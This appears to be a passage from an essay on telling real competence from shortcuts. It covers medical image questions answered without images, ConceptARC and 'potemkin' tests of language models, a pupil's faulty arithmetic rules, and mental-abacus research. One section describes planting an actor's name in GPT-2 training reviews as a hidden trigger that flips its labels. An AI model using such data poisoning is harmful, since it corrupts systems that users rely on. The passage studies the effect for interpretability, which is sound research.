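Those programs only sorted images, but newer multimodal models, which take both text and pictures, can answer exam questions. A typical question describes a patient, shows a scan or a photograph and offers several diagnoses. Leaving out the picture is the obvious way to test whether a model uses it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on 13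 openly available models with six collections of questions.

| Study | Questions | Solver | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gu and colleagues | 175 from NEJM that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six collections | Average of 13 models | 62.6% | 54.0% |

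A model that scores high without the image may be using relevant evidence rather than a shortcut, just as a good doctor can often make a diagnosis from the patient's history. But we then learn little from the score about whether the model can read a scan.

The 175 NEJM questions are better evidence. Clinicians agreed that these could not be answered without the picture, and the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Without the picture, GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out how, Gu and colleagues kept the picture hidden and changed the answer options. Reordering them lowered the score to 32.0%. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered it to 20.0%. When GPT-5 could see the picture, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected if the wrong options had become easier to reject.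 So the original options were helping GPT-5 when the picture was hidden. It may have remembered published questions or learned which diagnosis tends to be right in such a list, but the test does not show which.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 3.4% when it was given the 175 questions without their pictures. It sensibly declined to answer most of them, but its low score does not show that it reads pictures better than the other models.

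Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see the drop as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers, though they accept that the new pictures may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the pictures, since otherwise it would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the altered questions wrong.

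### How much can a model do without seeing?

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual scores, on average, on six standard sets of questions when the pictures were missing. This figure overstates the problem because some of the score would come from guessing. One set consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. Random guessing would score 50% on it, which is two thirds of the score of a model that usually gets 75%.

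In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it did better than the leading multimodal models, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must therefore contain enough clues for a very high score, so a high score on this test is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The experiment doesn't prove that the multimodal models used the same clues.

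Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the picture out without comment. They suggest that the model works differently in the two cases, though they did not examine its internals. Whatever the reason, a tester who announces that the picture is missing changes the instructions as well as removing the picture, and may underestimate how many questions the model can answer without it. When the researchers did not mention the missing picture, the models they tested often described one anyway.

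Wang and colleagues also ran finer tests than removing the whole picture. Writers of exam questions often make the right option longer and more detailed than the others. The researchers edited the options in 306 such questions so that the right one no longer stood out, but kept the picture and the correct answer the same. The models' average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. They chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited wrong options less often, which suggests that length had influenced their choices. The editing may also have made some wrong options more plausible, so length may not account for the whole effect.

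They also erased arrows, circles and other marks from 200 medical images. Some models had often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. Others lost more than three points. A tester can't assume that a model depends on a cue just because the cue is there, or even because the model mentions it.

One response is to build a test from questions that models cannot answer without the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left 240 of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1's score with the pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% or so expected from guessing among five options. Keeping only questions that the models had already got wrong also selects for questions that are hard for other reasons, which probably explains part of the fall. Asadi and colleagues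 recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models that were used to filter them.

Models do benefit from pictures when the text is not enough. *MedRealMM* (2026) tested leading models on real online consultations in China and found that pictures raised their scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) examined four smaller models and reports that very few questions in its medical tests could be solved from text alone. So how much a model seems to rely on pictures depends heavily on the questions. A hospital would learn more about whether a model can read its scans by testing the model on its own cases, with and without the scans, than by looking at a published score.

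### A cue that the researchers planted

Researchers have to guess which cues a medical model has learned to use. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this by planting a cue themselves. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted an actor's name in 0.3% of the training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

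They then changed only the names in new reviews. The model correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54% when the reviews named the actor from the negative training reviews. For negative reviews, naming the actor from the positive training reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabelled every review with the misleading name.

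Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect mainly to a few attention heads, parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They found these heads by patching activations between a review with a planted name and the same review with a neutral name. The heads responded strongly to the planted names and pushed the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review.

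With those heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, even though the name was still in the text. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. When the researchers copied only the activations along the suspected route into a positive review with a neutral name, they reproduced a little over half of the loss, so this route does not fully explain the shortcut.

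### When a solver passes the test

If a solver fails after losing a cue, we learn that it depended on that cue, but we learn much less if it succeeds. The September commission had found that Hans did not depend on any signal that a circus trainer would recognise. Many newspaper readers concluded that he could think. Stumpf protested that Hans might be using a signal nobody had thought of, which turned out to be true.

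*UniMod* (2026) describes programs that diagnose patients from images and text. On one collection of chest X-rays, the text alone gave better results than the images alone. Removing the text or the images shows which of them a program relies on, but not which cue within them. A program that needs the X-ray might still be reading a hospital's label in the corner.

A solver that relies on a cue may still do well when the cue is removed, because it has another way to reach the answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is common in language models, where several mechanisms of uneven quality often work on the same answer and one can make up for the loss of another. If a model's score stays the same after researchers even out the length of the answer options, it may never have used length, or it may have switched to another cue. Removing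 both cues at once could help settle this, but only if the tester has thought of both. A solver that passed every such test might be using a sound method, or it might be relying on a cue that nobody had thought to remove.

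## A schoolboy and puzzle-solving models asked to state their rules

Pfungst had to infer Hans's method from experiments, but a child can explain his own, and the explanation may surprise his teacher. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) describes a twelve-year-old he called Benny, whose teacher thought him one of her best pupils in the subject. Erlwanger had come to the school to help struggling pupils. Benny wasn't one of them, but he was happy to talk, and Erlwanger soon found that Benny believed 2/10 was 1.2 as a decimal.

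Benny's school used a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction, or IPI. Pupils worked alone through worksheets, and an aide marked their tests against an answer key. The pass mark was between 80 and 85%. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was one of a few pupils who had completed more units than the rest of the class.

### Benny's rules

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. For 2/10 he added 2 and 10, got 12, and wrote 1.2. In the same way, 429/100 became 5.29 and 400/400 became 8.00. He knew that 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5 and saw nothing wrong with that. To turn .5 into a fraction, he accepted any two numbers that add up to 5, such as 3/2 or 1/4.

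With decimals, he ignored the points, worked in whole numbers, and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. For .7 × .5 he got 35, counted two places and wrote .35, which is right. He treated .3 + .4 the same way, got 7, and wrote .07. He also had several rules for adding fractions. If the bottom numbers matched, he correctly added only the top ones. In some other cases he added the tops and the bottoms separately, so 2/1 + 1/2 became 3/3, or 1.

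| Problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | .024 | .024 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| .3 + .4 | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 7.41 | .48 |
| 2/1 + 1/2 | 1 | 2½ |
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | .2 |

Counting decimal places is the correct rule for multiplication. Suppose one number has the digits X and m decimal places, and the other has the digits Y and n places. Their product is

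(X/10^m) × (Y/10^n) = XY/10^(m+n),

which has m + n places, as Benny expected. But their sum is not (X + Y)/10^(m+n). Unless one of the numbers is zero, his rule gives the right sum only when both are whole. A test made up of multiplications would therefore never expose it, whereas a single question such as .3 + .4 would. On a test with eight multiplications and two additions, he could get both additions wrong and still score 80%.

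His rule for converting fractions to decimals nearly always gives the wrong answer. If the top number a and the bottom number b add up to less than 100, his answer is (a + b)/10. This equals a/b only when a = b²/(10 − b), which is true of four fractions: 5/5, 9/6, 32/8 and 81/9. A teacher who asked him to convert 9/6 would hear the correct answer, 1.5, and have no reason to suspect his rule.

Pupils could do some worksheet exercises without understanding decimals. One began by showing that 6 24/100 is 6.24, and a pupil could answer similar questions by copying the digits in order. When Benny scored below the pass mark, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal and that the answer key accepted only one. He wrongly concluded that his other rejected answers were also right but in the wrong form, so being marked wrong gave him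 little reason to doubt his rules. He called looking for the version in the key "a wild goose chase".

Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and tried to teach Benny the correct methods. Five weeks later, Benny correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 and 8/100 to .08, but he still said that .3 + .4 was .07. He also said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 7/10, and he thought both answers were right because only one of the problems used decimals. Measuring things bothered him more, because he knew that his height of 157.5 cm and his friend's height of 145.5 cm came to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30 cm.

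### What errors reveal about a procedure

Benny's mistakes were more informative than his correct answers, because few methods of any kind give .07 for .3 + .4, while every sound method of multiplying decimals gives .35 for .7 × .5. In *The case of the Case of Benny*, Leatham and Winiecke (2014) examined 253 publications that cite Erlwanger's study and found that about a quarter of the citations make the point that correct answers do not imply understanding. They also note that Erlwanger later stopped using the word "misconception" because it describes the child's work from an adult's point of view, and he wanted to describe the child's own system.

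John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed a systematic way of doing this for subtraction in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They argued that many pupils who get subtractions wrong are accurately following a faulty procedure, rather than carelessly following the right one. They divided subtraction into component skills and replaced some of these with faulty versions, which they called bugs. A computer could then work out the answers each bug would produce, and an investigator could compare these with a pupil's real answers.

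Suppose a pupil says that 207 − 86 is 281, when it is 121. He may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Or he may think that 0 minus any digit is that digit. Either mistake puts an 8 in the middle column. To tell which it is, the investigator could ask for 254 − 86. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would answer 232, while a pupil whose only mistake concerns zeros would correctly answer 168. Asking for 297 − 86 wouldn't help, because it involves no borrowing and both pupils would get it right.

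One wrong answer may only be a slip, so diagnosing a bug requires several errors that fit it. But Kurt VanLehn, who continued this line of research, found that some pupils switched from one bug to another between tests, or even within a test.

### When to believe what people say about their thinking

Benny told Erlwanger his rules, so Erlwanger had much less to work out for himself. Psychologists disagree about how far to trust such reports. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

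In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Asked why, they tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud as they work, or describe it immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud may slow them down, but it shouldn't change their procedure. Reports are less reliable if the investigator waits, or asks about a skill so practised that people no longer attend to its steps. Asking why is also riskier than asking what, because people may have to guess at a cause they never noticed. Investigators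 in the stocking experiment asked about such a cause, so its results are compatible with Ericsson and Simon's view.

Benny mostly described steps he had just carried out, such as adding 2 and 10, which people can usually report well. His account of what the decimal point meant was much harder to follow. Erlwanger could test Benny's rules by setting a new problem and checking whether the rule predicted Benny's answer. If Benny had made up a rule to satisfy him, it would probably have failed this test.

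### Grading the rules that models state

Language models can state rules too, although a model's statement may not describe how it reached its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) graded the answers and stated rules of three models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

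The models received every puzzle in two formats, with the grids shown either as pictures or as tables of numbers in which the digits 0 to 9 stood for colours. The researchers classed a rule as intended if it expressed the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. Four graders separately classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

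In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to fit the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude's rule instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works on all the puzzle's test grids, so no one could detect it from the answers alone.

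The table gives the percentage of all 480 puzzles for which each model produced the correct grid and the percentage for which it stated the intended rule. The models could write and run programs in these tests.

| Model | Format | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | 46.0% |
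| o3 | Pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People who had seen the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study got 73% right, slightly fewer than o3 did when given the puzzles as numbers. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. (Excluding rules that the graders could not classify raises the human figure to about 9%.) When the puzzles were given as numbers, accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule, but not how often Claude had. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 despite scoring 20 points lower.

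When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy understated how much all three models had understood. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong square made the whole answer wrong. A person with poor eyesight might similarly understand a puzzle and still colour the wrong squares.

These conclusions depend on whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in at least 92% of the cases they could check, whether or not the grid was correct. A match with a correct grid is weak evidence, because an intended and an unintended rule can produce the same grid. An error that follows from the stated rule, such as Benny's .07, is better evidence. The models were also less consistent than Benny. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class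 all three times in only a little over half the cases.

An unintended rule can still be a good one, so the share of unintended rules overstates the share of poor ones. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule checked whether a black area next to a cell connected to the edge of the grid. This is a sound way to define what lies outside a closed shape, and it would still work if the shapes changed, though the researchers treat it as a substitute for the idea of containment. Rules based on colour numbers, by contrast, would fail if the numbering changed.

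The researchers also tested directly whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the numbers by replacing the digits with symbols such as ! and &, without otherwise changing the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the harder collection on which ConceptARC is based, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The model may have been using numerical patterns, or it may just have had more practice with digits. People might use numerical patterns too if they saw the grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this.

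### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Unlike Benny, who followed the wrong rule he stated, language models sometimes state a correct rule and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but could not complete a verse that followed it. When asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly said no. They call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

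Their argument starts from the reason exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus for the same reason. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few good questions can rule them all out. Formally, an interpretation f marks each possible use of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

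f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for every f in F.

If a model can hold interpretations outside F, it may answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time when they had to edit an example or write one that met certain conditions.

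A consistent but mistaken idea of the concepts could have produced these errors. To check for this, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. If a model's idea was consistent, its answer should match what it had been asked to write, as Benny's would have. The two conflicted about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

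*Let's Look at Another "LLMs Lack True Understanding" Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim about people on the grounds that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. The post also questions the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and suspects that people would do better.

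Benny's second interview supports the objection. He knew by then that 8/100 was .08 and that 3/10 + 4/10 was 7/10, yet he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. People can evidently hold conflicting pieces of knowledge. But anyone who knew Benny's rules could predict his contradictions. Mancoridis and colleagues have not shown whether the models' contradictions are equally predictable.

A model might also understand a concept but apply it wrongly. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's performance can depend on the format of the question and on how the software splits text into pieces. People in experiments may also get instructions and practice that models do not. GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a failure of performance rather than competence,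 since the model recognised the mistake afterwards.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why a good definition may be weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person. When a person explains a concept well, we expect them to be able to apply it, and they usually can. Because a language model's mechanisms are so uneven, it may explain a concept well but apply it badly, so a tester has to check each ability separately.

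### Several uses of the same rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carried out the rule, say which of five new examples obeyed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%.

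Requiring five successes would lower anyone's score. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The change in ranking is therefore more informative than the drop in scores. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%), but passed all five extra tests on 39% of them, against 21% for MiniMax. So the share of puzzles solved was a poor guide to which model could do more with the rules.

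Beger and colleagues also checked whether the models' programs agreed with their other answers. When a program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The figure is low partly because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer. It does suggest that most of the errors did not come from following the program's rule, but people also break rules they can state. Some of the models' errors were probably slips. GPT-5.4 had passed all five extra tests on a group of 20 puzzles, but when the researchers repeated the tests ten times with new examples, it failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

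Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, measured how reliably models apply a single rule. They produced 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tested openly available models on them. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If it had either mastered each rule or missed it completely, both figures would have been about 63%. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids for about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these extremes, as expected if the model often had only part of a rule, or had the right rule and sometimes misapplied it.

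Mondorf and colleagues then looked for the rules in the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, recorded just after it had read the three examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations, even if they looked different and involved different concepts. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model apparently represents what kind of change a puzzle requires, which its answers alone would not have shown. But the researchers did not alter these activations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information to solve the puzzles.

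## Showing that a person calculates on an imagined abacus

Benny's wrong answers helped Erlwanger work out the rules Benny was using. Correct answers give an investigator much less information, because any of several sound methods could produce them. Many children in Japan, Taiwan, India and other parts of Asia learn to add on an abacus and later without one. They report that they picture an abacus and move its beads in their minds. Nobody doubts that they understand addition, but psychologists wanted to know whether they calculate with the imagined beads or add in words, as most people do, while merely picturing an abacus.

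### Adding with beads

The modern Japanese abacus, or soroban, is a frame of rods crossed by a bar. Each rod stands for one place in a number, such as ones, tens or hundreds. It has one bead above the bar, which counts as five when the user pushes it down, and four beads below, which count as one each when pushed up. To show 7, the user pushes the upper bead down and two lower ones up. A rod with no beads against the bar shows 0.

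To add 86 to 207, the user starts from the left. The tens rod shows 0, so she adds 8 by pushing the upper bead down and three lower beads up. The abacus now shows 287. The ones rod shows 7 and has no room for 6 more, so she adds 10 and takes away 4. The tens rod goes from 8 to 9, the ones rod from 7 to 3, and the abacus shows 293. Tom, who adds in columns from the right, gets the same total without passing through 287.

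With practice, abacus users can calculate very fast without the beads. *A Comparative Study of Korean Abacus Users' Perceptions and Explanations of Use* (Kim, 2016) describes an after-school class in Taiwan where the teacher read out 20 three-digit numbers as quickly as he could. Every child raised a hand after the last number, and the one he picked usually had the right total.

The psychologist James Stigler studied how abacus-trained children calculate, looking for signs that they were using an imagined abacus. If an abacus user loses track of an upper bead, one digit of the answer will be wrong by 5, so 293 might become 243 or 298. Forgetting to carry in written addition makes a digit wrong by 1 instead, as in Tom's 283. In 1984 Stigler reported that errors involving 5 were characteristic of abacus-trained children.

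He also asked about bead positions that occur partway through a sum on the abacus but not in written addition, such as the 287 above. Kim reports that answer times rose linearly with how late in the sum the position came. People seemed to run through the bead movements from the beginning until they reached it. This is good evidence that they could replay a sum on an imagined abacus, but perhaps they did so only because they were asked about beads. The errors are better evidence of what they normally do, because people made them without being asked about beads.

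### How many columns a person can picture

Visual working memory, which briefly holds what someone has just seen or is imagining, has room for about three or four objects. Four columns of an abacus contain 20 beads, far too many to picture as separate objects. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, Frank and Barner (2012) investigated how an abacus could fit into this memory. They ran three experiments with children in Gujarat, India, who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus.

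In one experiment, Frank and Barner made sums longer either by adding more numbers to the list or by adding more digits to each number. An abacus holds only the running total, so longer numbers need more columns but a longer list does not. The children found sums harder as the number of columns rose, but not as the list grew. They seemed able to picture three or four columns at a time, and four columns are enough to represent any number from 0 to 9,999. Frank and Barner concluded that visual memory stores each column as one object with its own internal detail.

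Someone who keeps a running total in words might also find long numbers harder than long lists, so this difference is not enough to show that the children were using images. Their limit of three or four digits is more informative, because people can hold about that many objects in visual memory, whereas most adults can remember about seven digits by repeating them to themselves. The comparison is loose, though, because remembering digits is harder while adding.

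Frank and Barner found similar limits when people with no abacus training read numbers from pictures of an abacus. Trained children therefore seem to rely on ordinary visual memory, which suits the layout of the abacus, rather than on a special capacity they have developed.

Two other studies support this. Lo and Andrews (2022), in *The Effects of Mental Abacus Expertise on Working Memory*, compared 79 Japanese experts with Australian and Japanese students who had not learned the technique. The experts did better only on tasks that involved arithmetic. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-modal Symbolic Representations of Number*, describe a trial in which 203 first-graders received either abacus training or extra lessons in ordinary mathematics, three hours a week for three years. Abacus training improved arithmetic more than the extra lessons did, but it did not improve spatial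 memory. Children who began with better spatial memory benefited more from the training, as we would expect if the technique depends on spatial memory.

But some experts can handle far more than four columns. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* (Ku, Hong and colleagues, 2012) describes one who made no mistakes when adding eight-digit numbers. Kim describes three champions who could remember 13 to 16 digits, although they had no such memory for letters or the names of fruit. Perhaps experts learn to group several columns into one larger unit. The limit of three or four columns is evidence about how the children in Gujarat calculated, but it may not tell us much about champions.

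### Calculating while doing something else

Researchers can also find out what a calculation depends on by giving people a second task to do at the same time. If both tasks need the same limited capacity, such as memory for words or for images, people will do worse on at least one of them. Tasks that need different capacities should interfere less. Psychologists call this pattern selective interference.

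They have often used it to study ordinary mental arithmetic. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* reports that such arithmetic depends mainly on the control of attention and on a store for speech sounds, and that carrying and borrowing demand more of both. The role of visual memory is less certain and depends partly on whether people see or hear the numbers.

Frank and Barner gave trained children and untrained adults either a speech task or a finger-tapping task while they did sums. Speech disrupted the untrained adults, as we would expect if they were adding in words. It also disrupted the trained children, but relatively little. Some disruption is compatible with an imagined abacus, because a person still has to take in the numbers and turn the final bead positions into an answer. But the experiment doesn't rule out that some children did part of the calculation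 in words.

One objection to results like these is that one of the interfering tasks may have been harder than the other. If a visual task disrupts abacus experts more than a verbal task does, the experts may be using visual memory, or the visual task may be demanding enough to disrupt anyone, whatever method they used.

To tell which, an investigator can look for people who show the opposite pattern. Hatano and Osawa did this in a 1983 experiment that Lo and Andrews describe. People saw or heard some digits, did another task, and then tried to recall the digits. Abacus experts did worse after a visual-spatial task than after a verbal one, such as answering simple questions about who was prime minister. People without the training did worse after the verbal tasks. This reversal between the two groups is called a double dissociation.

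A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain this. Let d(V) and d(W) be the difficulty of the visual task and the verbal task, and let h be the harm that a task of a given difficulty does to a group's recall. The groups may differ in how badly a second task affects them, but in both of them h should rise with difficulty. If the visual task is harder, so that d(V) > d(W), then

h(d(V)) > h(d(W))

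in both groups. If the verbal task is harder, the inequality reverses in both groups. Difficulty alone can never make it point one way for experts and the other way for everyone else.

This assumes that both groups find the same task harder. Experts might, for example, be unusually good at answering questions for reasons unrelated to the abacus. A later experiment by Hatano and colleagues, described in *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains*, makes that explanation less likely. They tested 54 abacus users in five groups of increasing skill. In more skilled users, a verbal task disrupted memory for digits less and a visual task disrupted it more. As Anderson's argument about mimicry implies, someone could still devise a verbal process that fits these results, but they would have to explain why practice with beads makes memory for words easier to disrupt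 with pictures.

Investigators can also measure how much calculating disrupts the second task. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes a study in which people tapped a sequence with the fingers of one hand while doing mental arithmetic. Each half of the brain controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half handles most language processing. When people heard the numbers, calculating disrupted the left hand more in abacus experts and the right hand more in other people. Reading words disrupted the right hand more in both groups, so the experts' brains were not simply organised the other way round. The evidence was weaker when people saw the numbers. The experts' left hands did only slightly worse than their right, which could have been due to chance, and other people showed no difference between hands.

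Many abacus users move their fingers as if pushing beads, so the process may involve movement as well as an image. Barner and colleagues found that users did about as well when blindfolded or keeping their hands still, but their scores fell sharply when they had to do a task that interfered with planning movements. The estimated fall was 3.9 times its standard error, while the effects of the blindfold and of still hands were each smaller than their standard errors. Barner and colleagues conclude that users need to plan the movements but not make them. However, the planning task may also have been more demanding than keeping still, so a comparison with untrained people would be useful here too. The role of movement may change with practice. *A Feel for Numbers* reports that intermediate learners did worse when they could not move their hands freely, while advanced learners did well with or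 without gestures.

### A stroke that removed the image

*Abacus in the Brain* (Tanaka, Seki and colleagues, 2012) describes a 57-year-old Japanese professor who temporarily lost the ability to picture an abacus. She had trained for three years as a child, reached the final of a competition two years in a row, and continued to use an imagined abacus as an adult. She said she had been able to repeat about 12 digits. In July 2009 she had a stroke that damaged a large area on the right side of her brain, including regions that are active when abacus experts calculate.

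A month later, she correctly answered all the arithmetic problems in a standard language test. At two months, a therapist asked her to repeat strings of digits, and she noticed that her image of an abacus had become too fragile to use. She remembered the digits by their sounds instead. At six months, she still knew her arithmetic and could work a real abacus, but she could not calculate on an imagined one. At 13 months, she reported that the image had recovered.

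Her memory for digits fits this account. By 13 months after her stroke, she could repeat eight digits in reverse order, almost as many as she could repeat forwards. Her backward memory for digits had improved since the stroke, while her forward memory for digits and her memory for letters had not changed. Someone who can picture the digits on an abacus can read them from either end, which is easier than reversing a string of sounds.

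Tanaka and colleagues scanned her brain at six and 13 months while she added series of ten numbers. After each series, she said whether a given number was the correct total. She made no mistakes in either session, so no one could have detected a change of method from her answers alone. But when she added two-digit numbers, Broca's area and two other regions on the left often involved in language were more active at six months than at 13. The left superior parietal lobule, a region near the top and back of the brain involved in visual and spatial tasks, was more active at 13 months. That region did not become noticeably more active when she thought of words in a category or gripped with her left hand.

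The change matches her report that she had gone back from words to images. But each of these regions is involved in many activities, and her brain activity might also have changed as she recovered from the stroke or got used to the task. She had also worked in neuropsychology for more than 25 years and may well have known what a researcher would expect to find.

After the second scan, she took an interference test. She saw eight digits for three seconds and had to recall them 15 seconds later. In between, she saw a series of pictures of abacuses, human faces or plain grey rectangles. She did 15 trials with each kind of picture. She recalled the digits correctly in 12 trials with faces and 12 with rectangles, but only six with abacuses.

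With so few trials, a gap at least as large as that between abacuses and faces would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If we combine the faces and rectangles, the figure is about 2%. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the abacus pictures may have been more distracting because they were more visually complex. This explanation is less likely because faces are also complex and did no more harm than rectangles, but that doesn't rule it out. Giving her the same test at six months, when she was remembering digits by their sounds, would have helped. If the abacus pictures had done no more harm than the others then, their complexity would be unlikely to explain why they halved her score seven months later.

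## A small network that adds by rotating points on a circle

Tanaka and colleagues could not see the abacus their patient imagined, so they had to infer her method from brain scans and an interference test. Researchers can record every number a small neural network computes, and many have done this with networks that learn modular addition, in which the numbers go round in a circle.

On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. To add modulo 12, you add as usual, divide by 12 and keep the remainder. 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves 2. Here 7 is the modulus, and the possible answers run from 0 to 6.

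Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They used a random 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, about 3,800, and went through them 40,000 times. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers then tested it on all the remaining sums, so they knew how it performed on every possible sum and only had to find out how it got the answers.

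### A long delay, then a jump

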